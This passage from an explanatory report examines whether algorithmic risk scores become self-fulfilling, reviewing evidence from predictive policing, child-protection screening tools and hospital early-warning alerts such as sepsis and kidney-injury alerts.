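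Ensign and colleagues also modelled the role of chance under the first rule. They treated the records as coloured balls in an urn. Each day the department draws a ball to choose which district to patrol, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. If crime is equal in both districts, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting records. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, A's share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. If they start with one each, every split is equally likely, so the department could end up sending nearly all its patrols to one district even though both have the same amount of crime.

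If one district has more crime than another, even the proportional rule eventually sends every patrol there. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%. The shift can be very slow in that case, because starting from equal records, the total number of records would have to grow about 1,500-fold on the average path before the higher-crime district got even two thirds of the patrols. It is faster if the software discards old records. In a simulation with Oakland data in which 1% of records disappeared each day, the model eventually sent every patrol to the higher-crime of two districts, although the estimated crime rates justified sending only 57%. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback loop but did not remove the error.

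### What happened when police used the forecasts

These models leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent the crimes the software counts, the next forecast for that place should fall, and the alert is self-defeating. Field studies have found some evidence of both effects.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studies a large American jurisdiction where PredPol added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its forecasts in November 2019. The change gave officers a new set of boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. The company kept calculating the old boxes but didn't send them out, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they never saw.

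Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per thousand flagged boxes per shift, or roughly 30%, and did not seem to shift to neighbouring areas. Calls about shots fired rose by just over half a call per thousand, perhaps because residents were readier to report gunfire with police nearby or because officers heard it themselves. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents also rose. The software used calls about shots fired as an input, so the increase in those calls would by itself have tended to raise later forecasts. But the other crimes fell by much more, so on balance the patrols probably lowered later forecasts for the same boxes, though they might raise forecasts made by software trained on traffic offences.

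Jabri also found that the benefits and burdens differed by race. In and around the flagged boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, disproportionately affected Black people.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013 compared an algorithm's crime forecasts with a human analyst's. Each day, officers in three police divisions got a map of 20 boxes from one or the other, chosen at random, and they did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler report in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analyst's. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly, and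 arrests did not rise across the divisions as a whole.

Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and so had an interest in the result, but the trial's design is a more important limitation. Officers had a map of risky places every day, so the trial couldn't show what happens without one. Switching maps daily also makes it nearly impossible to detect a feedback loop that builds up over months. And if patrols record extra crimes, dividing arrests by recorded crimes hides part of the effect. This last problem is probably small here because the algorithm targeted burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

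In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to carry on as usual without receiving forecasts, to tell officers about the flagged areas, or to add a marked or an unmarked car there. With marked cars, property crime was 31% lower than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the violent-crime phase, counts were 56% higher where officers were only told about the flagged areas and 24% higher with marked cars. Closer recording might explain these increases, but so might chance, because the flagged areas of the five comparison districts had only 24 violent crimes in total over the whole phase.

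Outside such studies, it is hard to find out whether officers go to the places the software flags. Gizmodo asked police departments that had used PredPol, and the few that answered either couldn't recall whether the forecasts had led to arrests or said they had not. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and its police chief blamed the budget, according to the Los Angeles Times. Santa Cruz later became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Chicago had given up its list of high-risk people by then but was still using forecasts of high-risk places in 2021.

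### Scores used to offer help

Risk scores can also be used to decide who gets a job or therapy. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a model on the police records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, nearly 17% were shot within 18 months, 106 times the city's average rate. A programme that halved that risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

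The researchers chose to predict shooting victims because many shootings never lead to an arrest, and police decide whom to investigate. A model trained on arrests would partly reflect whom the police already suspected. Closer police attention has much less influence on whether a gunshot wound enters the records. The predicted risks were accurate on average for each racial group. But the model could score only people with a police record, who made up 78% of Black male victims and at most half of the victims in other groups.

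A high risk doesn't mean that a programme will help. In the notation used earlier, Heller and colleagues predict Y(0), the outcome without a new intervention, so a trial is still needed to measure the response effect. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, ran one with 2,456 men. The programme, READI Chicago, offered an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. Some of the men were picked by an algorithm and others were referred, including by community outreach workers. They were at high risk, as the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men.

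The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2023) reports that the programme did not reduce violence overall but may have reduced arrests for shootings and homicides. Among men referred by outreach workers, both arrests and victimisations fell clearly. The gains were largest for those who also had a high predicted risk, so Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms may choose participants better together. Perhaps outreach workers can tell who is ready to accept help. Because all the men in the trial had already been selected for the programme, the trial did not measure whether selection itself had any effect.

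The police who visited McDaniel in 2013 also offered him help. In the summer of 2020, Charles Perry, who had been part of that visit, met him again and offered to help him find work or training. McDaniel refused. He saw the offer as part of the same system that had put him on the list, and said he couldn't trust it.

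## Do child-protection risk scores raise the risk to the families they flag?

Robert McDaniel could turn down the help the police offered him. Parents have much less freedom to refuse a child-protection agency, because it can ask a court to remove their child from home. Some American agencies now use software to score reports of abuse and neglect, and the best-known tools predict whether the child will be removed. The agency's response to a high score could therefore make the prediction come true, even if the child was in no more danger than before.

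### What the scores predict

American agencies receive about four million reports a year, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Many come from teachers, police officers and doctors, who must by law report their suspicions. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and then a screener or a small team decides whether to send an investigator to the home (screen the report in) or not (screen it out). The investigator can offer services or, in extreme cases, start the process of placing the child in foster care. If staff screen the report out, the family may never learn of it.

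Screeners often have a lot of discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 79% of reports in 2017 were in a category that covers neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). Staff could dismiss these reports without further assessment.

Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first of its kind in child welfare, in August 2016. The tool searches the county's records on a family and shows the screener a score from 1 to 20. Under the rules described in Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, the tool recommends an investigation if the score is 17 or higher and at least one child is 16 or younger, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. It recommends screening the report out if the score is below 11 and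 no child is under 12, but the screener can override this without approval. Investigators never see the score.

At first the tool predicted both removal and re-referral (another report about the same child). The county explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped re-referral because a high re-referral score might have little to do with serious abuse. Removal is a firmer sign of serious concern, since agencies seldom do it lightly, but it is also the agency's own decision. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years", which makes it easy to forget that the model was trained on removals.

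Suppose an agency investigates a share *s* of similar reports, and that a removal follows with probability r₁ after an investigation and r₀ without one. Then:

P(removal) = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, followed reports for two years and found that a child was removed after 13% of the reports it had investigated and 8% of those it had not. An agency with these rates that investigated 40% of reports would remove a child in 10% of cases. If an alert led it to investigate 80% of the same reports, it would remove a child in 12%, even though nothing about the children had changed. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because screeners try to choose the more serious reports for investigation, so part of the five-point gap would exist even if investigating had no effect on removals.

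A low score can be self-fulfilling in the same way. If the agency investigates none of the reports in the example, removals fall to 8%, and the prediction that a child will stay at home looks more accurate. Some of those children may be staying in homes where someone is hurting them, but in the removal data they look the same as children who are safe.

### A trial that looked at hospital records

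Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by measuring an outcome that the agency doesn't decide. They ran a trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, and used statewide hospital records to see what happened to the children. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. It randomly assigned families to a group whose scores staff could see or a group whose scores they couldn't, and kept a family in the same group if someone reported it again.

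The county's tool estimated the probability that a child would be removed within two years, which ranged from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that a child the agency later removed would score higher than a child it didn't remove about 76% of the time. The model left out the current allegation and relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. Teams of about five workers read the new report aloud before looking at the score. They didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

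Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that often go with abuse or neglect. The table gives the average number of visits per child in the group without scores, and the estimated change when staff had access to the scores.

| Type of hospital visit | Average without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
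| Admission with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visit related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment diagnosed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six estimates point towards less harm, but none is statistically significant by itself. For injuries, the data are consistent with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index that combines all six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children whom the agency removed during the trial and the rest. The share of children with the most extreme index values fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. This result is much clearer, but the researchers had not planned the comparison.

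An agency can still influence hospital records. An investigator may send a child to a doctor who finds an old injury, so the main analysis excluded the first 30 days. Frightened parents may also avoid hospitals, which would reduce recorded injuries but not actual ones. Grimon and Mills found no significant drop in hospital visits overall or in less urgent visits, which makes such avoidance less likely. A temporary fault hid the scores from staff for 11% of the children assigned to have them shown, and these children fared much like those in the other group.

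The improvement didn't come from investigating more families, or even more of those with high scores. With or without the tool, children with high scores were about as likely to get an investigation as children with low ones. The agency often already knows high-scoring families well, so this doesn't necessarily mean that staff ignored the tool. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

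The scores changed which families staff chose to investigate. Among children whom staff had screened out, later hospital harm was lower if the team had seen the scores. The agency did not intervene with these children, so the teams had probably become better at recognising who was safe. Among the children they investigated, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. Since chance had made the two groups alike, these differences suggest that the scores helped staff find the children in more danger.

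In their notes, teams with scores wrote slightly more often about siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving teams from piecing together the family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to consider that history.

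Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, also helped to lead the research programme behind the trial, but the hospital records are a fairly independent check. The trial is good evidence that an optional alert can reduce harm, and a high score did not lead to more investigations of a family. The trial can't show whether the scores made removal more likely, because the agency removed only 2% of the children and the trial had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals.

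### When the predicted outcome becomes more common

A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), did find an effect on removals. It covered 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Among children with the highest predicted risk, supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual case records placed more in foster care and gave more of them services. Little changed for children at lower risk. The agency later received fewer reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities.

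The meaning of this result depends on what the tool predicts. When the county was developing it, The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* described the target loosely as future involvement with child welfare. When county officials demonstrated the software to council members, they said more specifically that it predicts placement outside the home within the next year, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*. They put the probability at about 1% for children at very low risk and 38% for those at very high risk.

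If the trial used the same target, showing supervisors the score made foster care placement more common among the highest-scoring children, so the alert was a self-fulfilling warning of placement by the definition used here. It may still have been a self-defeating warning of abuse, because foster care may protect a child from a parent who would otherwise have hurt them.

In a hypothetical example, 38 of 100 top-scoring children enter foster care when supervisors can't see the score, and 45 do when they can. The seven extra children might all have suffered serious abuse had they stayed home, or they might all have been safe there and been removed needlessly. Either way, the placement figures are the same, and they make the high score look more accurate.

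The fall in later reports favours the first explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because neighbours and teachers have fewer occasions to report parents whose child has left home. Reports can also miss what is happening to children. In the Colorado trial, hospital harm fell, but the total number of new reports barely changed. Police reports fell by 12.5% and reports from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Allegheny County stopped predicting re-referral because of a similar weakness.

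The risk scores seem more likely to have improved targeting than to have simply increased needless removals, since placements were concentrated among the children at highest predicted risk and the agency heard of fewer problems afterwards. Fewer hospital-recorded injuries would be stronger evidence, especially among children who stayed at home and received services. Even then, a full account would have to include the harm separation did to the children and their parents.

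The demonstration in Northampton also revealed a possible problem with low scores. At that time, front-line screeners did not see them. When a screener wanted to dismiss a report, a supervisor checked it with the tool and could drop the matter without reading the file if the score was between 1 and 8. This rule saves time, but it removes a chance to notice that the new allegation is serious. If nobody then visits the family, the agency is less likely to discover that the low score was wrong.

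### How screeners use the scores

Other studies suggest that staff rarely change their decisions because of a high score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's removal from home within two years. These teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision.

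When a score conflicted with the team's own view, the workers said that the software gave too much weight to old records and missed the context. They did not oppose the tool in principle, and their complaint was reasonable, because a family's history may have little bearing on today's allegation. But the complaint also gave them a ready reason to dismiss any score they disagreed with. Before the tool was introduced, its developer, the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), scored the county's old reports and found that staff had screened out many of the children with the highest scores and investigated many with the lowest. The developers saw this as a reason to introduce the tool. Given the transcripts, some of those decisions may instead have reflected information that the workers had and the software lacked.

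In another county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant that the software could show scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this for a larger comparison, with about 130,000 observations of people named in reports between 2020 and 2023. It compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was introduced. For example, if investigations fell from 40% to 34% in the morning and from 40% to 38% in the afternoon, the method would attribute a fall of four percentage points to the tool. This assumes that morning and afternoon decisions would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

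Access to the scores led staff to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose the less intrusive assessment more often for families they screened in. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change noticeably. The effects were modest and faded over time. Vaithianathan helped develop tools of this kind, so the study isn't fully independent, but its finding of small, fading effects does little to promote them.

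Allegheny's tool showed call workers the wrong score for some reports, which let Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether the workers simply obeyed it. The workers were not ignoring the tool, since their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced it, but they did not follow its mistakes indiscriminately. They leaned slightly towards a mistaken score when they needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. Having to justify disagreeing with an alert may matter more than the alert's "high risk" label.

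Colorado's teams could disregard a score without giving a reason, and Northampton's supervisors had the authority to act on one. These differences may help explain why only one of the two trials found more intervention in the highest-scoring cases. The stage of the case may also matter, because a screener can only decide whether someone should visit, while a supervisor overseeing an investigation can influence services and placement more directly.

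Allegheny County's 2019 evaluation concluded that the tool and the policies around it may have slightly lowered accuracy for children whom staff screened out. But later research reviewed by Haim and Vaithianathan found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in investigations, case openings and removals.

### Families that agencies already watch

Critics of these tools object to the data as well as to how staff use the scores. Poor families often have more contact with benefits offices, public clinics and other services whose staff must report suspected abuse or neglect, so more people can report them, even if their children are no worse off than others. Each report adds to the family's record, which makes a later score higher. If a high score leads to another investigation, that adds to the record too, much as extra patrols can raise a neighbourhood's crime forecast.

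This argument is strongest for tools that rely on the agency's own records of families. The developers of the Colorado tool say that most of its predictive power comes from past contact with child protection, and parents can't remove an old report by caring well for their children. According to LehighValleyNews.com, an Associated Press investigation found that Allegheny's tool may flag parents with disabilities at a higher rate, which led to an inquiry by the US Department of Justice.

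Hospital data suggest that the scores measure more than surveillance. In the Colorado group whose scores staff never saw, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across racial and income groups. A score that reflects real danger can still exaggerate it for families under closer observation. The loop also depends on high scores leading to more investigations, and neither Colorado's trial nor the study of morning meetings found that they did.

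The scores may even have protected some families from unnecessary attention. Colorado's teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores when they couldn't see the scores, but the rates were comparable when they could. A low score may have made workers question their first impression of a family. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. A county with a larger Black population and more reports about poor families might get different results.

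Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, used data from more than a million maltreatment investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary of the results for 121 counties, the tools had no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments. They narrowed racial gaps but may have increased interventions for children from poor families. Many of those tools informed decisions after an investigation had begun, when a high score can affect more than whether a caseworker visits the family.

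### Parents who stay silent

Critics also worry that fear of the agency keeps parents from asking for help. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, about their dealings with doctors, schools and social services. Many worried that these professionals would report them. They seldom avoided the services altogether, but they were careful about what they revealed, and some hid hardships that the services might have relieved. For example, a mother who doesn't mention that she has run out of food may avoid a report but also miss a referral to a food bank.

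If risk scores increased this fear, they could cause harm that comparing screening decisions would not detect. A child's situation might get worse because a parent kept quiet, and if the child were later removed from the home, the removal would seem to confirm the original warning. Software that uses benefits or social-service records gives parents another reason to worry, since a request for help might be recorded in the data. Douglas County's model, for example, was built partly on records of eligibility for public welfare.

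Fong's interviews are about fear of child protection in general, and there is no direct evidence that risk scores make that fear worse. Families rarely know their scores. Allegheny doesn't let families or their lawyers see them, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. Parents who don't know their score can still react to more frequent visits, or to news that the agency is searching their records.

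The Colorado trial offers only limited reassurance. Families whose scores staff could see did not use hospitals significantly less than families whose scores were hidden, so letting staff see a family's score probably didn't keep many parents away from hospitals. But both groups lived in the same county, and the trial would have found no difference between them if local news about the tool had frightened both equally.

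Researchers could test whether a scoring tool drives parents away from services by comparing changes in counties that introduce one with changes in similar counties that don't. They would need to track routine check-ups, benefit applications and visits to family support services, and ask parents what they had heard about the scoring. A drop in applications that began with news of the tool, and was largest for services whose records it used, would be much better evidence than a general fear of being reported. They would also have to check whether children's injuries increased, because parents might avoid an intrusive service without putting their children in more danger.

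## Do early-warning scores and alerts help or harm hospital patients?

Hospital staff already have the flagged patient in their care and can start a drug, a fluid drip or a transfer to intensive care within minutes. Child-protection staff who see a high score must still decide whether anyone should visit the family. Researchers have also run much larger randomised trials of alerts in hospitals than in policing or child protection. Several of the hospital trials counted deaths, which hospitals record regardless of how closely staff were monitoring the patient.

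### Scoring one patient by hand

An early-warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs so that staff notice a patient getting worse before an emergency. Hospitals across NHS England use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) for adults, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. NEWS2 gives each of seven observations 0 to 3 points. The table shows the scores for an invented patient with a chest infection.

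| Observation | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review by a doctor or another qualified clinician, and 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by staff with critical-care skills. Suppose the nurse gives this patient oxygen while waiting for the doctor, and her saturation rises to 96%. She loses the point for low saturation but gains two for needing oxygen, so her total rises to 7. The higher score is reasonable, because a patient who needs oxygen to reach 96% is sicker than one who doesn't, but it means part of the score reflects what staff have already done.

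Machine-learning alerts use many more inputs. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The current version combines 66 pieces of information into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

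Scores that use more data don't always give better warnings. Inside Precision Medicine reports a comparison of six scores on nearly 363,000 stays in Yale New Haven hospitals. Only one of the three AI scores predicted deterioration better than the original NEWS. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available AI tool, predicted it less well than NEWS.

### From the alert to the bedside

Hospitals differ in whom they alert and what response they expect. Some alerts go to the patient's nurse and doctor, who may order blood tests, fluids or antibiotics. Others go straight to a rapid response team of critical-care staff, who come to the bedside. A few systems only show a coloured icon or a graph, which staff are free to ignore.

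An alert can help by getting patients treated sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

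An alert changes nothing if staff already know about the problem, ignore the alert or have no effective treatment. It does harm if it leads them to give fluids to someone whose heart can't cope with them, or antibiotics to someone without an infection. It can also pull a doctor away from a sicker patient. That harm is easy to miss because the sicker patient may never have had an alert.

### Kidney alerts and the deaths at two hospitals

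The best evidence that a hospital alert may have killed people comes from a trial of warnings about acute kidney injury, in which the kidneys suddenly lose their ability to filter blood. The condition causes no symptoms of its own, and staff often miss it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. For about half, a pop-up appeared when anyone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. For the rest, the computer only recorded when the pop-up would have appeared. The pop-up offered a list of tests but didn't recommend any treatment.

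Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups. Staff responded only slightly to the alerts, ordering a fluid drip for 38.4% of the patients with alerts and 34.8% of the others.

The results were much worse at the two hospitals that did not train doctors. There, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 patients without alerts (8.6%).

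Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.003). The death rate without alerts was also the same as it had been at these hospitals two years before the trial, so the comparison group's death rate wasn't unusually low. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the risk of death was still 58% higher with alerts, down from 82%. Before the alerts started at any hospital where harm later appeared, the researchers had already decided to look for differences between hospitals.

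However, the researchers hadn't planned to group the hospitals by teaching status. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and a grouping chosen after seeing the results may show harm by chance. A test across all six hospitals, which avoids this choice, gave a borderline result (p = 0.05). At the four teaching hospitals, 213 of 2,680 patients with alerts died (7.9%), compared with 232 of 2,585 without alerts (9.0%). If the alerts caused the extra deaths at the other two hospitals, there must be some reason the same pop-up did no harm at these four.

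Nobody has found a mechanism either. "We don't have one clear culprit," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). Wilson and colleagues tested whether fluids, drugs, kidney consultations, the type of staff who received the alert or the number of other alerts could explain the increase in deaths, and none did. Dialysis and worsening kidney injury did not increase, which makes it harder to blame kidney treatment for the deaths.

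Before the 2021 trial, Wilson's group tested a kidney alert on 2,393 patients at a single hospital and found no clear effect on deaths, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that surgical-ward patients in that earlier trial received more dialysis if they had alerts. But in the 2021 trial, the effect on the combined outcome was similar for surgical and medical patients. The second trial therefore didn't clearly confirm the first trial's evidence of a risk to surgical patients, and the result on deaths at the non-teaching hospitals needs a similar retest.

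Wilson and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much to conclude. They call the finding "hypothesis generating", but also write that their assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". "Hypothesis generating" seems right, because the result is a good reason to stop assuming that pop-ups are harmless but doesn't establish that they kill patients in non-teaching hospitals.

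Kidney alerts were not associated with fewer deaths in a later analysis of 13 studies with 41,837 patients, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, but also with more dialysis.

### Trials of sepsis and deterioration alerts

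Trials of other alerts have had better results. SCREEN (Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals. The alert appeared if a patient met at least two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The patient scored above would meet only the criterion for fast breathing. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested software that estimates how worried nurses are from how often and when they record observations. In 2026, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark reported on a heart-ward display that showed patients' changing risk.

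| Trial | What staff saw | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | An alert to the nurse and doctor | 60,055 admissions | Deaths 3.2% with alerts, 3.1% without; 15% lower after adjustment |
| CONCERN | A green, yellow or red icon | 60,893 hospital stays | Deaths 0.55% with the icon, 0.95% without |
| Heart ward | A graph of each patient's risk | 10,422 visits | No change in a combined measure of deaths and emergencies |

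SCREEN's result looks odd because about the same share of patients died with and without alerts. Timing explains this, since all the wards began without visible alerts and switched them on at randomly chosen dates. Most admissions with alerts therefore came later, when the pandemic had made patients sicker. Critical Care Reviews notes that 11.8% of patients admitted to wards with alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others.

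An invented example shows how this can hide a benefit. Suppose that without alerts, 3% of patients die in the first year and 4% in the second, and that alerts cut both rates by 15%. If three quarters of the admissions without alerts are in the first year and three quarters of those with alerts are in the second, the overall death rates are 3.25% without alerts and 3.19% with them. The adjustment recovers the 15% reduction only if it captures how patients and treatments changed over those months. That is hard to do in a pandemic, so SCREEN is moderately good evidence that the alert saved lives.

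CONCERN's result is more striking, but the trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there, the trial counted only the transfer. Unplanned transfers were more common with the icon, which could have made deaths seem rarer. But the extra transfers can't explain the whole difference in deaths. At the comparison group's rates, the units with the icon would have had about 133 more deaths and 58 fewer transfers than they did. Even if all 58 extra patients had died after their transfer, more than half of the reduction in deaths would remain.

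Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the counted events. If the icon prompted staff to discuss such orders earlier, some deaths would have gone uncounted, and the published numbers don't show how many.

The developers had trained the model to predict deterioration, which included transfer to intensive care. Staff made these transfers at a 25% higher adjusted rate when they saw the icon. The warning was therefore self-fulfilling for intensive care, although it apparently reduced deaths. Similarly, the scores in Northampton County seem to have increased foster care while reducing later reports of maltreatment.

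The heart-ward trial found no benefit, but its staff partly undid the randomisation by moving sicker patients into beds with the display. The researchers had to drop from the analysis the 11% or so of patients who moved into or out of these beds. The display also required no particular response, so the trial provides little evidence about alerts that summon a team.

In another randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software warned physicians about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Among the trial's 15,965 patients, fewer died when their physicians received the warnings.

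Studies without randomisation tend to be more favourable, but some have a serious flaw. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, reports that 1.06% of flagged patients had a cardiac arrest if staff reassessed or treated them within a day, compared with 2.07% if staff didn't. But staff chose whom to reassess or treat, and they may have missed patients on busier or less well-run wards, where arrests were more likely anyway.

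*RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports a before-and-after comparison that avoids that flaw. It covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals that began sending Epic's deterioration alerts straight to rapid response teams. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays in which a team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The hospitals trained their staff at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole fall in deaths to the software. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a randomised trial of a cardiac-arrest alert in Korea.

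### False alarms and extra antibiotics

Most sepsis alerts are false, even when the model ranks patients well. Tuttle and colleagues studied a model with an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Among 1,000 such patients, the model flags about 20 of the 33 with sepsis and about 120 (12.4%) of the 967 without it, or six false alarms for every true one.

Clinicians see separate alerts rather than a single prediction per patient. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the number of false alarms per true one rose to 24 and the AUC fell to 0.62. Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it appears so that it interrupts staff less. In this study, muting for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms caused later true alerts to be muted.

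Staff who see too many alerts may start to ignore them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Researchers have measured false alarms much better than fatigue. In SCREEN, on wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the flagged patients and doctors for 72%. Fatigue may explain the missing acknowledgements, but so may emergencies elsewhere or staff going to the bedside without clicking. Wilson's trial generated about 38 alerts per patient, including the silent ones, but the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths.

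Among flagged patients in SCREEN, 80.8% received new antibiotics on wards with visible alerts, compared with 72.2% on the other wards. Across all patients, the odds of a new infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotics, were 30% higher on the wards with visible alerts. Per 1,000 admissions, those wards had about 1.5 more of these infections and an estimated five fewer deaths. Their patients also acquired fewer drug-resistant bacteria and did not spend more days on antibiotics overall. Some of the extra prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but we can't tell how many from the trial.

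The increase in dialysis is more worrying. The odds of starting it were 20% higher with alerts, or roughly seven more patients per 1,000. Five fewer deaths can't easily account for seven more people on dialysis, though some of these patients may have needed it only because the alert had kept them alive. Fluids may have contributed, since staff gave them within 12 hours to 14.4% of flagged patients with visible alerts and 6.8% of those without.

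### Treated patients and late alerts

Like the readmission alert described earlier, a sepsis alert can look like a false alarm because the response to it succeeded. Suppose that 30 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 15 of them. In the patients' records, 15 alerts then appear correct and 85 appear false, although 30 of the patients were in danger.

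Most false alarms are not cases where staff responded to an alert and prevented sepsis. The hospitals in Tuttle's study ran the model silently, so nobody could have prevented sepsis in response to its scores, and there were still six false alarms for every true one.

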